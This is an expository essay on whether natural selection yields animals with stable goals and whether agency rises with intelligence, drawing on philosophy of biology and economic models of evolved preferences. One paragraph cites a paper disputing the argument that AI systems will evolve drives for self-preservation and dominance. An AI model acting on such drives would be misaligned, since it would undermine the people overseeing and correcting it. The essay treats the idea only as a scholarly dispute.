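# Does natural selection produce agents with stable goals, and does agency grow with intelligence?

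## What natural selection, goals, agency and intelligence mean here

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. It accounts for eyes, wings and much behaviour. Animals look for food, avoid predators and court mates, and they often persist when something gets in the way, so they seem to have goals. The animals that people regard as the most intelligent, such as apes and crows, seem to pursue their goals most flexibly. Biologists, philosophers and some writers on artificial intelligence have drawn general conclusions from these observations.

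People often conflate two claims here. The first is that selection tends to produce agents with stable goals. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) give a version of this claim in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*. They argue that an evolved system's implicit goal is survival and reproduction, because selection has eliminated the systems that failed to achieve it, and that the system pursues this goal by seeking food when hungry, warmth when cold and safety when threatened. The second claim is that agency grows with intelligence. In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes a sequence of roughly this kind among the ancestors of humans. Early vertebrates, in his account, were goal-directed agents. Early mammals became intentional agents and early apes rational ones, and the first humans added an agency that they shared with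 one another.

Either claim could be true without the other. Selection could give every animal stable goals without agency growing with intelligence, if a worm corrected its course towards food as reliably as a chimpanzee does. Agency could also grow with intelligence without goals being stable, if more intelligent animals were far better at choosing and correcting their actions but what they pursued changed with mood, company and experience. Greater intelligence might even make goals less stable, since an animal that learns more has more ways of coming to want something new.

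### Selection and foresight

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, reduce the theory of natural selection to four claims: organisms reproduce their design, offspring inherit it, designs vary, and differences in design cause differences in the rate of reproduction. Suppose some monkeys in a population like sweet things slightly more than others do, and their offspring inherit the liking. If ripe fruit is the best source of energy in the forest, and the monkeys with the stronger liking raise more young on average, the liking spreads without anyone intending it. Over thousands of generations, such small changes can accumulate into an organ or a behaviour that fits its surroundings very closely.

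Natural selection fits animals to past surroundings. An animal gets its genes at conception, and by then the selection that shaped them is over. Tooby and Cosmides call whatever the animal meets afterwards "an unknown future" for that process. Selection now under way will shape later animals but doesn't explain the design of living ones. So future usefulness cannot make a trait spread. If stable goals evolved, they (or whatever produced them as a side effect) must have brought a net reproductive benefit while they were spreading.

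### Fitness, function, drive and goal

Everyday talk about what an animal "wants" mixes up fitness, function, drive and goal. A monkey's fitness is its expected success in leaving descendants, or copies of its genes. The success is "expected" because lightning may kill even a very well-designed monkey, so Tooby and Cosmides attach fitness to designs rather than to individual lives. The function of the monkey's sweet tooth is to obtain energy, because that effect explains why the sweet tooth spread. Its drive is hunger, together with a liking for sweetness, which can get the monkey moving even if it doesn't picture an outcome. Its goal might be the fig at the end of a particular branch. The fig counts as a goal because the monkey heads for it from wherever it is sitting and finds another route when a branch breaks.

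A calorie-free sweet would satisfy a monkey's sweet tooth without serving its function, which is to get the monkey calories. A sterile monkey that eats well will leave no descendants, even though its sweet tooth works perfectly.

The liking for sugar exists because, in the forest, eating sugar led to descendants. Selection did not require anything inside the monkey to register that connection, so an animal can seek sugar without having descendants as its goal. An animal that did have that goal would change course when sugar stopped leading to descendants, much as it changes course when the branch breaks. People do not do this reliably. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the site Read the Sequences, uses ice cream as an example. Extra calories do harm where food is abundant, but human taste buds still favour sugar and fat as they did fifty thousand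 years ago.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that humans inherit a mechanism that dampens sexual interest in anyone they lived with in their first years, because for most of human history such people were close relatives. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. The mechanism worked as it always had, but here it ruled out suitable partners. A person trying to have descendants would have taken into account that these companions were not kin, which everyone on the kibbutz knew.

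Organisms may still have goals. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some psychological mechanisms steer behaviour until the world matches a state represented inside the animal. They object to the idea that this state is fitness, which they say confuses the evolutionary process with the minds it produced. Busseniers and colleagues qualify their opening formula later in the same paper, conceding that some systems have goals that are independent of their survival or go against it.

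### From reflexes to plans

A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards from varied starting points and despite disturbance. Busseniers and colleagues illustrate goal-directedness by contrasting a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which uses the same wind to reach a harbour, zigzagging against it if necessary. How we describe a goal depends on the timescale we consider. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, observe that a cheetah's goal can equally well be described as catching prey or producing offspring. The pursuit of prey is easier to check, because we can see within a few seconds whether the cheetah turns when the gazelle does.

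It helps to rank the ways systems steer by how much the outcome of an action can affect what the system does next. Fixed responses rank lowest. For example, a puff of air makes an eyelid close whether or not closing it does any good.

In feedback control, a device measures a quantity and acts to reduce its difference from a set value, as a thermostat does by turning the heating on or off. In a refinement called integral control, the controller keeps adjusting its output for as long as any gap remains. If *r* is the set value, *y* the measured value and *u* the controller's output, then *u* changes at the rate *k*(*r* − *y*), where *k* is a positive constant. The output can stop changing only when *y* equals *r*, so if the system settles, it settles at the set value, even with a steady draught from the window. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*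 (Yi, Huang and colleagues) finds integral control in swimming bacteria, where the feedback resets the cell's sensing system after each change in its surroundings. *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) explains that this reset lets the bacterium detect further changes against a wide range of backgrounds. The loop holds the cell's own signalling activity steady, not its nearness to food. The bacterium drifts towards food because it changes direction less often while conditions are improving, so an observer who calls food the goal is describing a result of the circuit, not its set value.

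An animal that learns to pursue an outcome ranks a step higher. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, set two conditions for calling an action goal-directed: it must reflect knowledge of what the action brings about, and the animal must want that result at the moment of choice. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food unpalatable. If the rat presses less in a test where no food arrives, its knowledge of the food's current value was guiding it. If it keeps pressing as before, the pressing has become a habit. Long practice tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits, so an animal can move down the ranking as well as up.

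Planning with a represented goal adds a search through several steps. Dolan and Dayan describe a planner that starts from its present situation, follows the branching paths of possible actions and their consequences, and picks the path with the highest total worth. This requires some internal map. Rats that had explored a maze with no food in it later learned the way to food faster than newcomers did, which suggests that they had formed a map while exploring. The boundary between learned pursuit and planning is blurred, because even the lever-pressing rat appears to act with a representation of the goal in memory, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*.

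A single body can contain all of these. A person may blink, keep a steady temperature, press the button of a drinks machine and plan a journey within the same minute. A higher rank also doesn't imply more stable goals. A thermostat ranks low but may keep one goal for twenty years.

A testable definition of agency is the degree to which a system selects and corrects its actions according to their outcomes. Biologists have not agreed on this or any other definition. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell describes agency as the capacity to act for one's own reasons, while the philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that the word is often a fancy synonym for flexible behaviour. Okasha's own, stricter condition is "unity of purpose", which requires an organism's traits to contribute to one overall goal. Mitchell's colleague Henry Potter thinks researchers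 can make progress by developing measures for the different dimensions of agency.

To test whether agency grows with intelligence, a researcher has to measure the two separately. Intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across varied situations, and solving problems largely means selecting and correcting actions, which is also part of agency. If a researcher scores both from the same puzzle, they will rise together by definition. Stand-ins for intelligence such as brain size are crude, but they are attractive partly because they can be measured separately from agency.

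### Stable in what respect?

A goal may stay the same across situations, across a lifetime or across generations.

Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment that bears on whether goals are stable across situations. Experimenters trained thirsty rats to press a lever, some for water and some for a salt solution. Neither group was short of salt during training. When the experimenters later deprived both groups of salt, the rats that had worked for the solution pressed more avidly than the others, though the lever now delivered nothing. Their pursuit of salt was not stable, since it depended on the state of the body. Yet one could equally say that the rats had a constant goal, keeping a certain level of salt in the body, which required different behaviour when salt was low. Anyone who claims that a goal is stable therefore has to specify whether the goal is to obtain something, such as salt, or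 to maintain a bodily state.

A goal can be stable within a lifetime or across generations. A person who works for forty years towards owning a farm has a goal that is stable within a lifetime, while one who gives up the idea at thirty does not. Goals can be stable across generations even if no individual keeps the same ones throughout its life. Many animals change their goals on an inherited schedule, as when a young mammal pursues milk and an adult pursues mates, and that schedule may be the same in the animal's parents and its great-grandchildren. The human taste for sugar is also stable across generations. Selection acts on what parents pass to offspring, so it bears most directly on this kind of stability, and stability within a lifetime needs a separate argument.

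### Consistent choice

Economists and philosophers describe a chooser with a single set of goals more exactly. Suppose we offer the monkey a fig, a nut and a leaf, two at a time, and it prefers the fig to the nut and the nut to the leaf. Transitivity requires that it also prefer the fig to the leaf. If it does, we can give the items scores, say 3, 2 and 1, so that the monkey always takes the item with the higher score. These scores are a utility function. The scores 100, 2 and 1 would work equally well because only the order matters, and the monkey doesn't need to have any numbers in its head.

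Now suppose that it prefers the leaf to the fig. The fig must then score higher than the nut, the nut higher than the leaf and the leaf higher than the fig, which is impossible with any set of numbers. More generally, a utility function exists for a finite set of options exactly when preferences are transitive and complete, where "complete" means that the chooser can compare every pair (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015).

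The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. If a monkey with the circular preferences starts with the leaf, it will trade the leaf for the nut, the nut for the fig, and the fig plus a small payment for the leaf. It has then lost the payment and gained nothing, but this happens only if its surroundings offer the trades in that order.

Some philosophers doubt that reason requires transitivity. Those on Larry Temkin's side of the debate argue that different comparisons may depend on different features. Someone might prefer car A to B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its beauty, without making a mistake. John Broome answers that if a comparison changes what an option is like for the chooser, the description of the option should include that change. This preserves transitivity, but if "a leaf instead of a fig" and "a leaf instead of a nut" are different options,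 the monkey never went in a circle, and no choices it could make would show that it had. An experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as the same option.

Coherence, the degree to which choices fit a single consistent set of goals, is different from stability. A monkey's choices among the three foods could be perfectly coherent on Monday and again on Tuesday, even if it reversed its ranking between the two days.

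### A tendency and a law

If goals became more stable, or agency greater, in some branches of the tree of life, that would be a tendency in those branches rather than a general law. A general law may allow exceptions, but it has to specify the conditions under which the result is likely, and it has to hold in lineages that weren't chosen because they show the result. Tomasello's sequence covers only creatures ancestral to humans. Anyone who starts from an unusually intelligent species and traces its ancestors backwards will probably find that intelligence rose along that line, even if it went up and down at random in the tree as a whole. Related species also provide little independent evidence, because twenty kinds of ape may have inherited their large brains from one ancestor.

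A law would need a mechanism as well. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of the matching coastlines on either side of the Atlantic, which were a curiosity until plate tectonics explained them. A mechanism shows how far a pattern should extend, which matters especially when people apply the pattern to things that did not evolve as animals did. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, disputes Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire the drives for self-preservation and dominance typical of evolved creatures. It argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. Settling the dispute requires more than a list of animals that have these drives. One has to know which features of selection produced the drives and whether those features are present in the case of AI systems.

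## Whether organisms have goals or are only described as having them

A biologist who writes that swallows fly south because they want to escape the cold may be describing what happens in a swallow's brain or explaining why the habit evolved. These claims need different evidence, and biologists and philosophers disagree about whether either is literally true. The disagreement affects what later evidence can show, because selection cannot have produced a goal that exists only in someone's description.

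### Three settings for goal talk

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) distinguishes three settings in which biologists say an organism has a goal. The oldest is a mid-twentieth-century debate about processes that reliably reach an end point, such as a tadpole becoming a frog or a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched.

The definition of a goal as something a system moves toward from varied starting points and despite disturbance comes from this debate. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended it, but it has several difficulties. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but few people would say the marble has a goal. A salmon may head for a stream that has dried up, so its goal cannot simply be the state it ends in. Most behaviour also fits several goals equally well. Okasha concludes that goal-directed processes form a real category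 only if they share some inner mechanism. He thinks the best candidate is an inner state that represents the end point and helps to bring it about.

Experiments can at least rule out some proposed goals. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water every day. The plankton respond mainly to light, but the benefit that explains this movement is probably something that varies with light, such as safety from predators. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the light while keeping the danger the same. The result could show that a proposed goal is wrong, but not whether anything inside the plankton represents a level of light.

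Students of animal behaviour use "goal-directed" more strictly, for animals that act from something like a belief and a desire. An insect flying towards a lamp would not qualify. Okasha thinks that some animals other than humans probably do, because their nervous systems resemble ours and share an ancestry with them. He also uses *Portia* spiders to warn against attributing goals too readily. These spiders hunt by making long detours, during which they lose sight of their prey, and they seem to survey the ground before setting out. Experiments found that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision.

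Biologists also use the language of goals in evolutionary explanations. They may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha takes this as a metaphor, because a bee's nervous system is too simple for such a wish. The "want" stands for the evolutionary function of eating the eggs. The survival-and-reproduction formula of Busseniers and colleagues is another example of goal language in evolutionary explanation.

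### Unity of purpose

Okasha thinks biologists would lose something if they stopped saying what a bee "wants" and described only functions, because functions belong to traits, while goals belong to whole organisms. For example, a meerkat's alarm call has a function, but the meerkat itself "wants" to warn its companions. Describing the meerkat this way assumes that its traits work toward the same goal.

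Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose, and the overall goal he has in mind is fitness. He compares an organism without this unity to a person whose aims clash so badly that we can no longer say what they are trying to do. Most organisms come close to unity because they have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict. One is fair meiosis, the cell division that gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm.

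Okasha's justification covers the organisms that selection produces, but not selection itself, which writers sometimes picture as Mother Nature choosing among designs. The main reason, according to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, is that the models in which selection maximises fitness rest on restrictive assumptions, so no theory guarantees that selection maximises fitness in general. Okasha also worries, as Veit (2021) reports in *Agential thinking*, that the picture encourages people to imagine evolution heading for ever fitter and finally perfect organisms. A lineage may therefore consist of well-unified organisms that nothing aimed to produce.

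Biologists who regularly use the agent concept consider some of this debate irrelevant. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, observes that a trait can have an optimum only if the optimum serves some agent's goal. To predict how many eggs a bird should lay, a biologist has to say what the number is best for. The biologist can then compare the prediction with real nests without believing that any bird lays exactly the best number, just as biologists accept models of rabbit populations that allow fractions of a rabbit. This is a good defence of the agent concept as a way to generate predictions, but it gives no reason to think that the bird itself steers towards having descendants.

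### When genes in one body favour different outcomes

An organism's traits may not all serve the same end, because genes in the same body can work against each other, which is called intragenomic conflict. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y. All their surviving sperm carry the X, but they produce far fewer viable sperm than other males, which is bad for the fly. Sperm production in these males therefore serves the X chromosome, even though their courtship still serves the fly's reproduction.

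Genomic imprinting, in which a gene has different effects depending on which parent it came from, creates a subtler conflict. Suppose that a mother will have her next litter by a different, unrelated male. If a pup in the present litter takes extra milk, its chance of surviving rises by 0.10, but the mother will have, on average, 0.30 fewer surviving pups later. A gene copy that the pup got from its mother has a one-in-two chance of being in each later pup, so the extra milk adds an average of 0.10 surviving copies in the present litter and removes 0.15 later. A copy that the pup got from its father gains the same 0.10 and loses nothing, because the later pups will not carry it. Selection therefore favours versions that increase milk-taking in genes that act when they come from the father, and versions that limit it in genes that act when they come from the mother.

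More generally, let *b* be the benefit to the pup, *c* the resulting loss of later pups, and *p* the probability that a later pup has the same father. The maternal copy does better from extra milk when *b* > *c*/2, and the paternal copy when *b* > *pc*/2. The two copies conflict when *b* is between *pc*/2 and *c*/2. If the mother keeps one mate for life, *p* is 1 and the conflict disappears.

It is hard to say how much milk the pup "wants". A gene that acts the same way whichever parent it came from would lose 0.075 on average, so it would favour taking the milk, and one might call that the pup's own interest. But if imprinted genes also influence how hard the pup sucks, no single interest explains its behaviour. Gardner points out that the conflict is between individual stretches of DNA rather than between genetic variants, because the same variant may come from the mother in one pup and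 from the father in another.

The evolutionary theorist Robert Trivers went further and suggested that people literally have a maternal self and a paternal self, often at odds. Okasha finds the idea interesting but speculative and takes no position on it. Unity of purpose and stability of goals are separate properties, so conflict among genes need not make behaviour waver. The pup might head for the nipple consistently, with a level of greed that is a compromise between its two sets of genes. An animal with no conflict among its genes might still change what it pursued from hour to hour.

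Okasha's condition also needs a threshold, and Wilson doubts that it has one. If every trait must have evolved for the organism's fitness, cases like the fruit fly and the pup suggest that hardly any organism is an agent. If some disunity is tolerable, as Okasha accepts, the condition no longer determines when a biologist should attribute goals to a gene instead of the organism. Wilson's example is the red fire ant, whose workers kill queens with a particular genotype at a gene called Gp-9. A biologist could attribute the goal to a variant of the gene, which is eliminating its competitor, or to the ants, which detect the difference by smell and attack, and both descriptions fit. Unity therefore looks like a matter of degree, and whether something counts as an agent depends partly on where one draws the line.

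### Whether agency comes with life itself

Some biologists think this caution is misplaced because living things are obviously agents. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) argue that there is no life without agency, which they define as the autonomous activity by which an organism maintains itself and operates in its surroundings. A trout, for example, actively holds its place in a current that would otherwise carry it downstream. Such activity continues even at rest, when a person's cells use and regenerate an estimated 1.7 kilograms of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, every hour.

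One account divides agency into five levels. At the lowest, an organism maintains its metabolism and boundaries. The next levels are growth and maturation, then directed activity, such as a bacterium moving along a nutrient gradient, and then flexible pursuit, such as a lion changing its approach during a hunt. At the highest level, an organism acts on a goal conceived in advance. People routinely do this, but a lion that has just eaten does not plan a hunt for the day after tomorrow.

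Rosslenbroich and colleagues say that the lowest level of agency has no outward direction and no major goal. The agency they find in all life is therefore self-maintenance, which an organism could have without steering towards anything outside itself. The steering that interests people who ask about goals begins two levels above that.

DiFrisco and Gawne, whom Bourrat and Barron cite as defenders of biologists' traditional caution, call biological agency a concept without a research programme. On this view, goal-directed behaviour is something biologists have to explain, not an explanation in itself. They can already explain it through natural selection, which accounts for why the behaviour exists, and through the study of mechanisms, which accounts for how it works. Saying that a wound closes because the organism has the goal of healing does not let anyone predict which wounds will stay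 open, but studying the chemical signals between cells might.

Attributing goals without reference to selection also leads to odd results. Every animal tends towards death from many starting points and despite disturbance, but nobody calls death its goal. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males kept away from females live longer. Someone who assumed that animals aim to stay alive would call this a malfunction, but we have to count offspring to find out whether it is an adaptation. Humans are an exception, because they can invent goals, such as winning at chess, and report them. A few other animals with complex nervous systems may be too.

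These arguments are strong against the view that agency is an extra ingredient that neither selection nor mechanism can explain, but much weaker against the view that agency is the degree to which a system corrects its actions. Researchers can measure that degree by blocking an organism's path or moving its food, and selection may well explain the result. Sceptics also object that calling bacteria slightly agential is like calling the wingless ancestors of birds slightly able to fly, which would not help anyone understand flight. The comparison is a fair warning against crediting bacteria with faint intentions. But biologists can still compare how well different organisms correct their actions, just as palaeontologists can compare the forelimbs of dinosaurs and birds.

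### When goal talk is warranted

Bourrat and Barron try to make the dispute manageable by separating two questions. The first is whether a thing is a candidate for having goals, and the second is whether describing it in terms of goals helps to explain it. To answer the first, they propose imagining that the thing is removed from its place and put somewhere else in its normal environment, then asking whether it could maintain itself and reproduce.

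A human gene fails the test because cells copy it only as part of a larger stretch of DNA in the nucleus. A heart fails unless a surgeon connects it to the right vessels. Most whole organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies, since beekeepers routinely move entire hives. Things of similar size can get different results. Unlike ordinary genes, some retrotransposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves from place to place in the genome) pass within the cell because they encode the proteins they need. Bourrat and Barron admit that choosing the "normal environment" is partly arbitrary. They also deliberately made the test easy to pass. A dandelion passes as easily as a crow, so the test helps identify what might have goals but doesn't measure how flexibly anything pursues them.

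Describing something as having a goal can be useful even when it has none. "The heart is for pumping blood" is a good short explanation, although the heart could not have goals, and a full mechanical account would fill a book. Goal talk can also suggest hypotheses, but it can hide details that matter. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen and raise her offspring, which obscured the fact that workers collectively control the queen. In the 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards explained various behaviours as being for the good of the group, and critics objected that this ignored how selection acted on the individuals in it.

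### The charge of "Darwinian paranoia"

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith regards the danger as more serious. Agential thinking is the habit of describing evolution as a contest between entities with goals and strategies. In passages that Veit quotes from *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith calls it "something of a trap". It draws on mental tools that people use for dealing with one another, and they find it hard to stop once they start. He borrows Richard Francis's term "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. Psychologists have good evidence that people over-attribute goals. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short animation of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions.

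The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2011), in a set of reviews of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, calls the label a brilliant piece of propaganda and complains that the book contains no cases of biologists whom agential thinking led astray. He adds that Godfrey-Smith cannot avoid such thinking himself, since he writes of higher levels "suppressing" the activities of lower ones. Dennett accepts that this talk mixes the literal with the metaphorical, but he sees no need for a sharp line between having beliefs and behaving as if one had them. In his view, the test is whether treating something as an agent helps us predict it.

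Veit tries to supply the missing cases. Cells of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* normally float separately in broth. Mutants that make glue form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then appear that use the oxygen but make no glue, and the mat collapses as they multiply. Biologists called them cheats, which suggested that a successful group would have to get rid of them. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed instead that the cheats could act as seeds, since they can leave a collapsing mat and start another. In an experiment that began with 140 beakers, Hammerschmidt and colleagues found that groups whose life cycle included the cheats became fitter than groups that had to eliminate them.

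The case shows that a loaded word can make a good hypothesis harder to notice. It is weaker evidence against agential thinking in general, because the mistake may have been choosing the wrong role for these cells, and Veit concedes that the right role is hard to judge in advance. Biologists also found the better hypothesis while the old vocabulary was in use.

Godfrey-Smith also argues that an agent pursuing a goal over thousands of generations has to last that long, at least as a series of copies, whereas natural selection can work in a population where every individual is unique and merely resembles its parents. Anyone who describes evolution as the pursuit of a goal therefore assumes that something persists to pursue it. If goals then seem stable across generations, the stability may come from that assumption.

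### What follows for the two claims

On Okasha's account, selection tends to produce organisms that we can treat as having a goal, because it favours ways of suppressing conflict inside them. But that goal is always fitness, whether the organism is a moss or a chimpanzee, and it is stable only because the biologist holds it fixed. The account does not cover whether a chimpanzee keeps wanting the same things. It also gives no reason to expect agency to grow with intelligence, since a plant with little genetic conflict could have more unity of purpose than an intelligent mammal with a lot of it. Bourrat and Barron's test has similar consequences, because it covers only the goals of surviving and reproducing.

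If Rosslenbroich and colleagues are right that all life has agency, selection among living things cannot have first produced it, though it could still have raised some lineages to higher levels of agency. They define the top two levels by flexible decisions and planning, and they say that both levels require a complex nervous system. On their scale, then, agency rises with intelligence largely by definition.

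For the sceptics, saying that selection produces goal-directed organisms means, for most organisms, only that selection produces adaptations, which is true but not new. In their view, only humans and perhaps a few other species have goals in a richer sense, too few cases to establish a general law about agency and intelligence. Dennett's position, that agency is a matter of how much one gains by treating something as an agent, allows comparisons across more species. Researchers could ask whether goals predict the behaviour of crows better than simple rules do, and whether the advantage is smaller for spiders.

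A "goal" can be defined as an outcome that an animal adjusts its behaviour to when an experimenter moves that outcome, blocks it or makes it worthless. Under this definition, experiments can test the claims that natural selection produces agents with stable goals and that agency grows with intelligence. The first claim would fail if animals adjusted to few outcomes in this way, or did so only briefly, and the second would fail if quick learners did so no better than slow ones.

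## Models of why selection would build goals into an animal

Many organisms get by on fixed responses, so anyone who thinks that selection tends to produce goals has to explain what an animal gains from having them. The economist Arthur Robson's explanation is that an animal does best if it inherits a liking for certain things and works out for itself how to get them. A monkey can find out where the fruit is this week, but one lifetime is too short to learn which foods lead to more descendants. Selection is far too slow to adapt monkeys to where the fruit is this week, but over many generations it spreads a liking for the foods that have led to more descendants.

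### Fixed values and free actions

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, borrow a model that economists use for firms. A firm's owner (the principal) wants profit but doesn't see the firm's daily operations. The manager (the agent) does, so the owner leaves daily decisions to the manager and designs a contract that rewards the manager for profit. In the biological version, selection is the principal, the animal is the agent, and the animal's inherited likes and dislikes are the contract.

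This is only an analogy, since selection doesn't plan or choose. When Robson and Robalino write that evolution "knows" something, they mean it has been true long enough for animals suited to it to take over the population.

Their main model concerns an animal that can look for *I* kinds of food in *J* places. While it looks for food *i* in place *j*, it has a probability *p*ᵢⱼ of finding one unit in each period. Let πᵢ be the share of its time that it spends on food *i*, so that the shares add up to 1. If it searches often enough for luck to average out, it obtains food *i* at the rate πᵢ*p*ᵢⱼ. Its rate of producing offspring is then

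λ(π₁*p*₁ⱼ, π₂*p*₂ⱼ, …)

Here *j* is the place the animal has picked for each food, which may differ between foods, and λ is a function that increases with the supply of every food.

If the probabilities stayed the same for thousands of generations, selection could fix the animal's whole routine. The animal would go to the richest place for each food and divide its time to maximize λ, and it wouldn't need to value anything. But if the probabilities change too fast for selection to follow, and the animal can still observe them, the best design is an animal with λ as its utility function. It ranks combinations of food as λ does and chooses its own places and times.

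Robson and Robalino do not specify the form of λ. Suppose it is the square root of the fig supply plus the square root of the nut supply. The animal then maximises λ by dividing its time in proportion to its chance of finding each food. If those chances are 0.6 for figs and 0.2 for nuts, it should spend three quarters of its time on figs, which gives a λ of about 0.89. If the chances swap the next year, an animal that inherited the old division of time gets a λ of about 0.77, a loss of 13 per cent. An animal that inherited λ as its utility function still has the same values, but it switches to spending three quarters of its time on nuts, which keeps λ at about 0.89.

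### Why animals value food and sex instead of offspring

Robson and Robalino argue that selection would make animals value food and sex in themselves, not just as means to offspring, because offspring are too few to learn from. In a stable population, each couple has two on average.

They illustrate the problem with two options. Option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B yields one with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. A is better, with an average of 5/3 offspring against 4/3, but an animal that values only offspring cannot know this at first. Suppose it tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and chooses at random if they tie. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The options tie with probability 4/9, and the animal then chooses A half the time. It therefore settles on A with probability 4/9 +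 2/9 = 2/3, and on B with probability 1/3.

An animal born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. It has 5/3 offspring on average, while the animal that experiments has 14/9 after its trials. If this difference recurs in every generation, the experimenter's line will be about half as numerous as the other after ten generations. More trials would help little. Even after twenty breeding attempts, ten with each option, the experimenter would choose wrongly about 6 per cent of the time.

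Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, make the same point about facts that an animal cannot practically discover. Nobody is born knowing that children are healthier when their parents' immune systems are compatible, but people seem to like the smell of compatible mates. If animals understood all such facts, a desire for offspring would be enough. Since they don't, an added liking for certain foods or smells can make up for what their own experience leaves out. Rayo and Robson prove, under restrictive mathematical assumptions, that such additions can lead an animal to the action that would be best given both what it knows and the information accumulated through selection.

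An animal of this kind will sometimes give up expected offspring for more food. Rayo and Robson think that people do something similar, and point out that when incomes rose during the demographic transition, families had fewer children. That fits their model, but also many other explanations.

The two-option example explains why values should be inborn instead of learned by counting offspring, but not why an animal should have values at all, since an animal with a reflex for choosing A would do exactly as well as one that prefers A. The case for values over reflexes rests on the foraging model, where the best action keeps changing.

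### Vromen's objections

The philosopher of economics Jack Vromen disputes that case in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, which examines Robson's earlier papers, particularly *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). In that 2001 paper, an animal faces a "bandit problem", named after slot machines, in which it must find by trial and error which of several gambles gives the best results. Robson argues that an animal whose utility function reflects its expected number of offspring can adapt rapidly to any set of gambles by following a simple rule of thumb.

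Under the rule, the animal tries two gambles in turn, keeps a running total of the difference between them, and stays with whichever is ahead once the difference passes a set value. Vromen doubts that this is simple for an animal, which would have to keep an accurate total over a long period while doing other things. He suggests a simpler rule, which is to repeat an action if it was satisfying enough and otherwise switch. An animal following this rule needs almost no memory, but it might keep switching between a good gamble and a bad one forever. So an animal gets the full benefit of the utility function only if it is already quite clever, although Robson holds that preferences evolved before rationality. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained why intelligence would evolve in animals that already have preferences.

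He also objects that Robson never shows that our ancestors competed with automata, animals whose every choice was innate. Without that evidence, a model in which an animal outcompetes automata doesn't show how real animals evolved. Rayo and Robson do little to answer this objection. They reject the automaton because an animal that makes inferences is probably more efficient than one with an immense list of inherited instructions, an argument they themselves call speculative.

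Vromen's own candidate is an animal with many specialised mechanisms, each of which responds to its own kind of situation. One might deal with finding food and another with avoiding predators. Each mechanism could be fairly rigid, but the animal would still behave flexibly because different situations would activate different ones. Vromen takes this idea from evolutionary psychology and from research on mental shortcuts. It makes goals less stable than in Robson's model, which treats preferences as the fixed starting point of a decision, because here the mechanisms produce preferences, which can change during a lifetime as the animal's experience changes.

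Robson also claims that any rule that works for every set of gambles must make the animal choose as if it had the right utility function. Vromen replies that an animal with completely innate behaviour can also choose as if it had a utility function. The result therefore describes how the animal's choices fit together but doesn't show what produces them.

Some of this criticism is weaker against the foraging model, because foraging is a more natural problem than playing a slot machine, and an animal that inherits its valuation of food doesn't need to keep a tally of its offspring. But the animal still has to estimate its chances in each place and compare the alternatives, and Robson and Robalino don't test it against one that relies on a collection of specialised mechanisms. Vromen allows that Robson's conclusions may be right, but argues that the models don't establish them.

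### Drives or preferences

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking what minds are for. In his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*, Godfrey-Smith, the critic of agential thinking, set out the environmental complexity thesis, that cognition has the function of helping organisms deal with a world that varies in ways that matter to them. The thesis doesn't imply that every organism in a varied world will evolve a complicated mind, because the disadvantages of such a mind may outweigh its benefits.

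Kim Sterelny developed the idea in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), and Spurrett (2015) explains and criticises it in *The Natural History of Desire*. Sterelny begins with the detection system, in which one cue triggers one response. For example, a cockroach runs when hairs on its head register a gust of air. This response takes few resources, and it works as long as gusts usually come from predators. But other animals can exploit a response to a single cue. Some predators imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, then eat the fireflies that approach.

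Where cues are ambiguous or deceptive, selection can favour animals that combine several of them. A reed warbler judges whether an egg is a cuckoo's by its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. If an animal can also respond to the same situation in several ways, it benefits from an inner record of the world that can guide many actions. Sterelny thinks such records are the forerunners of beliefs.

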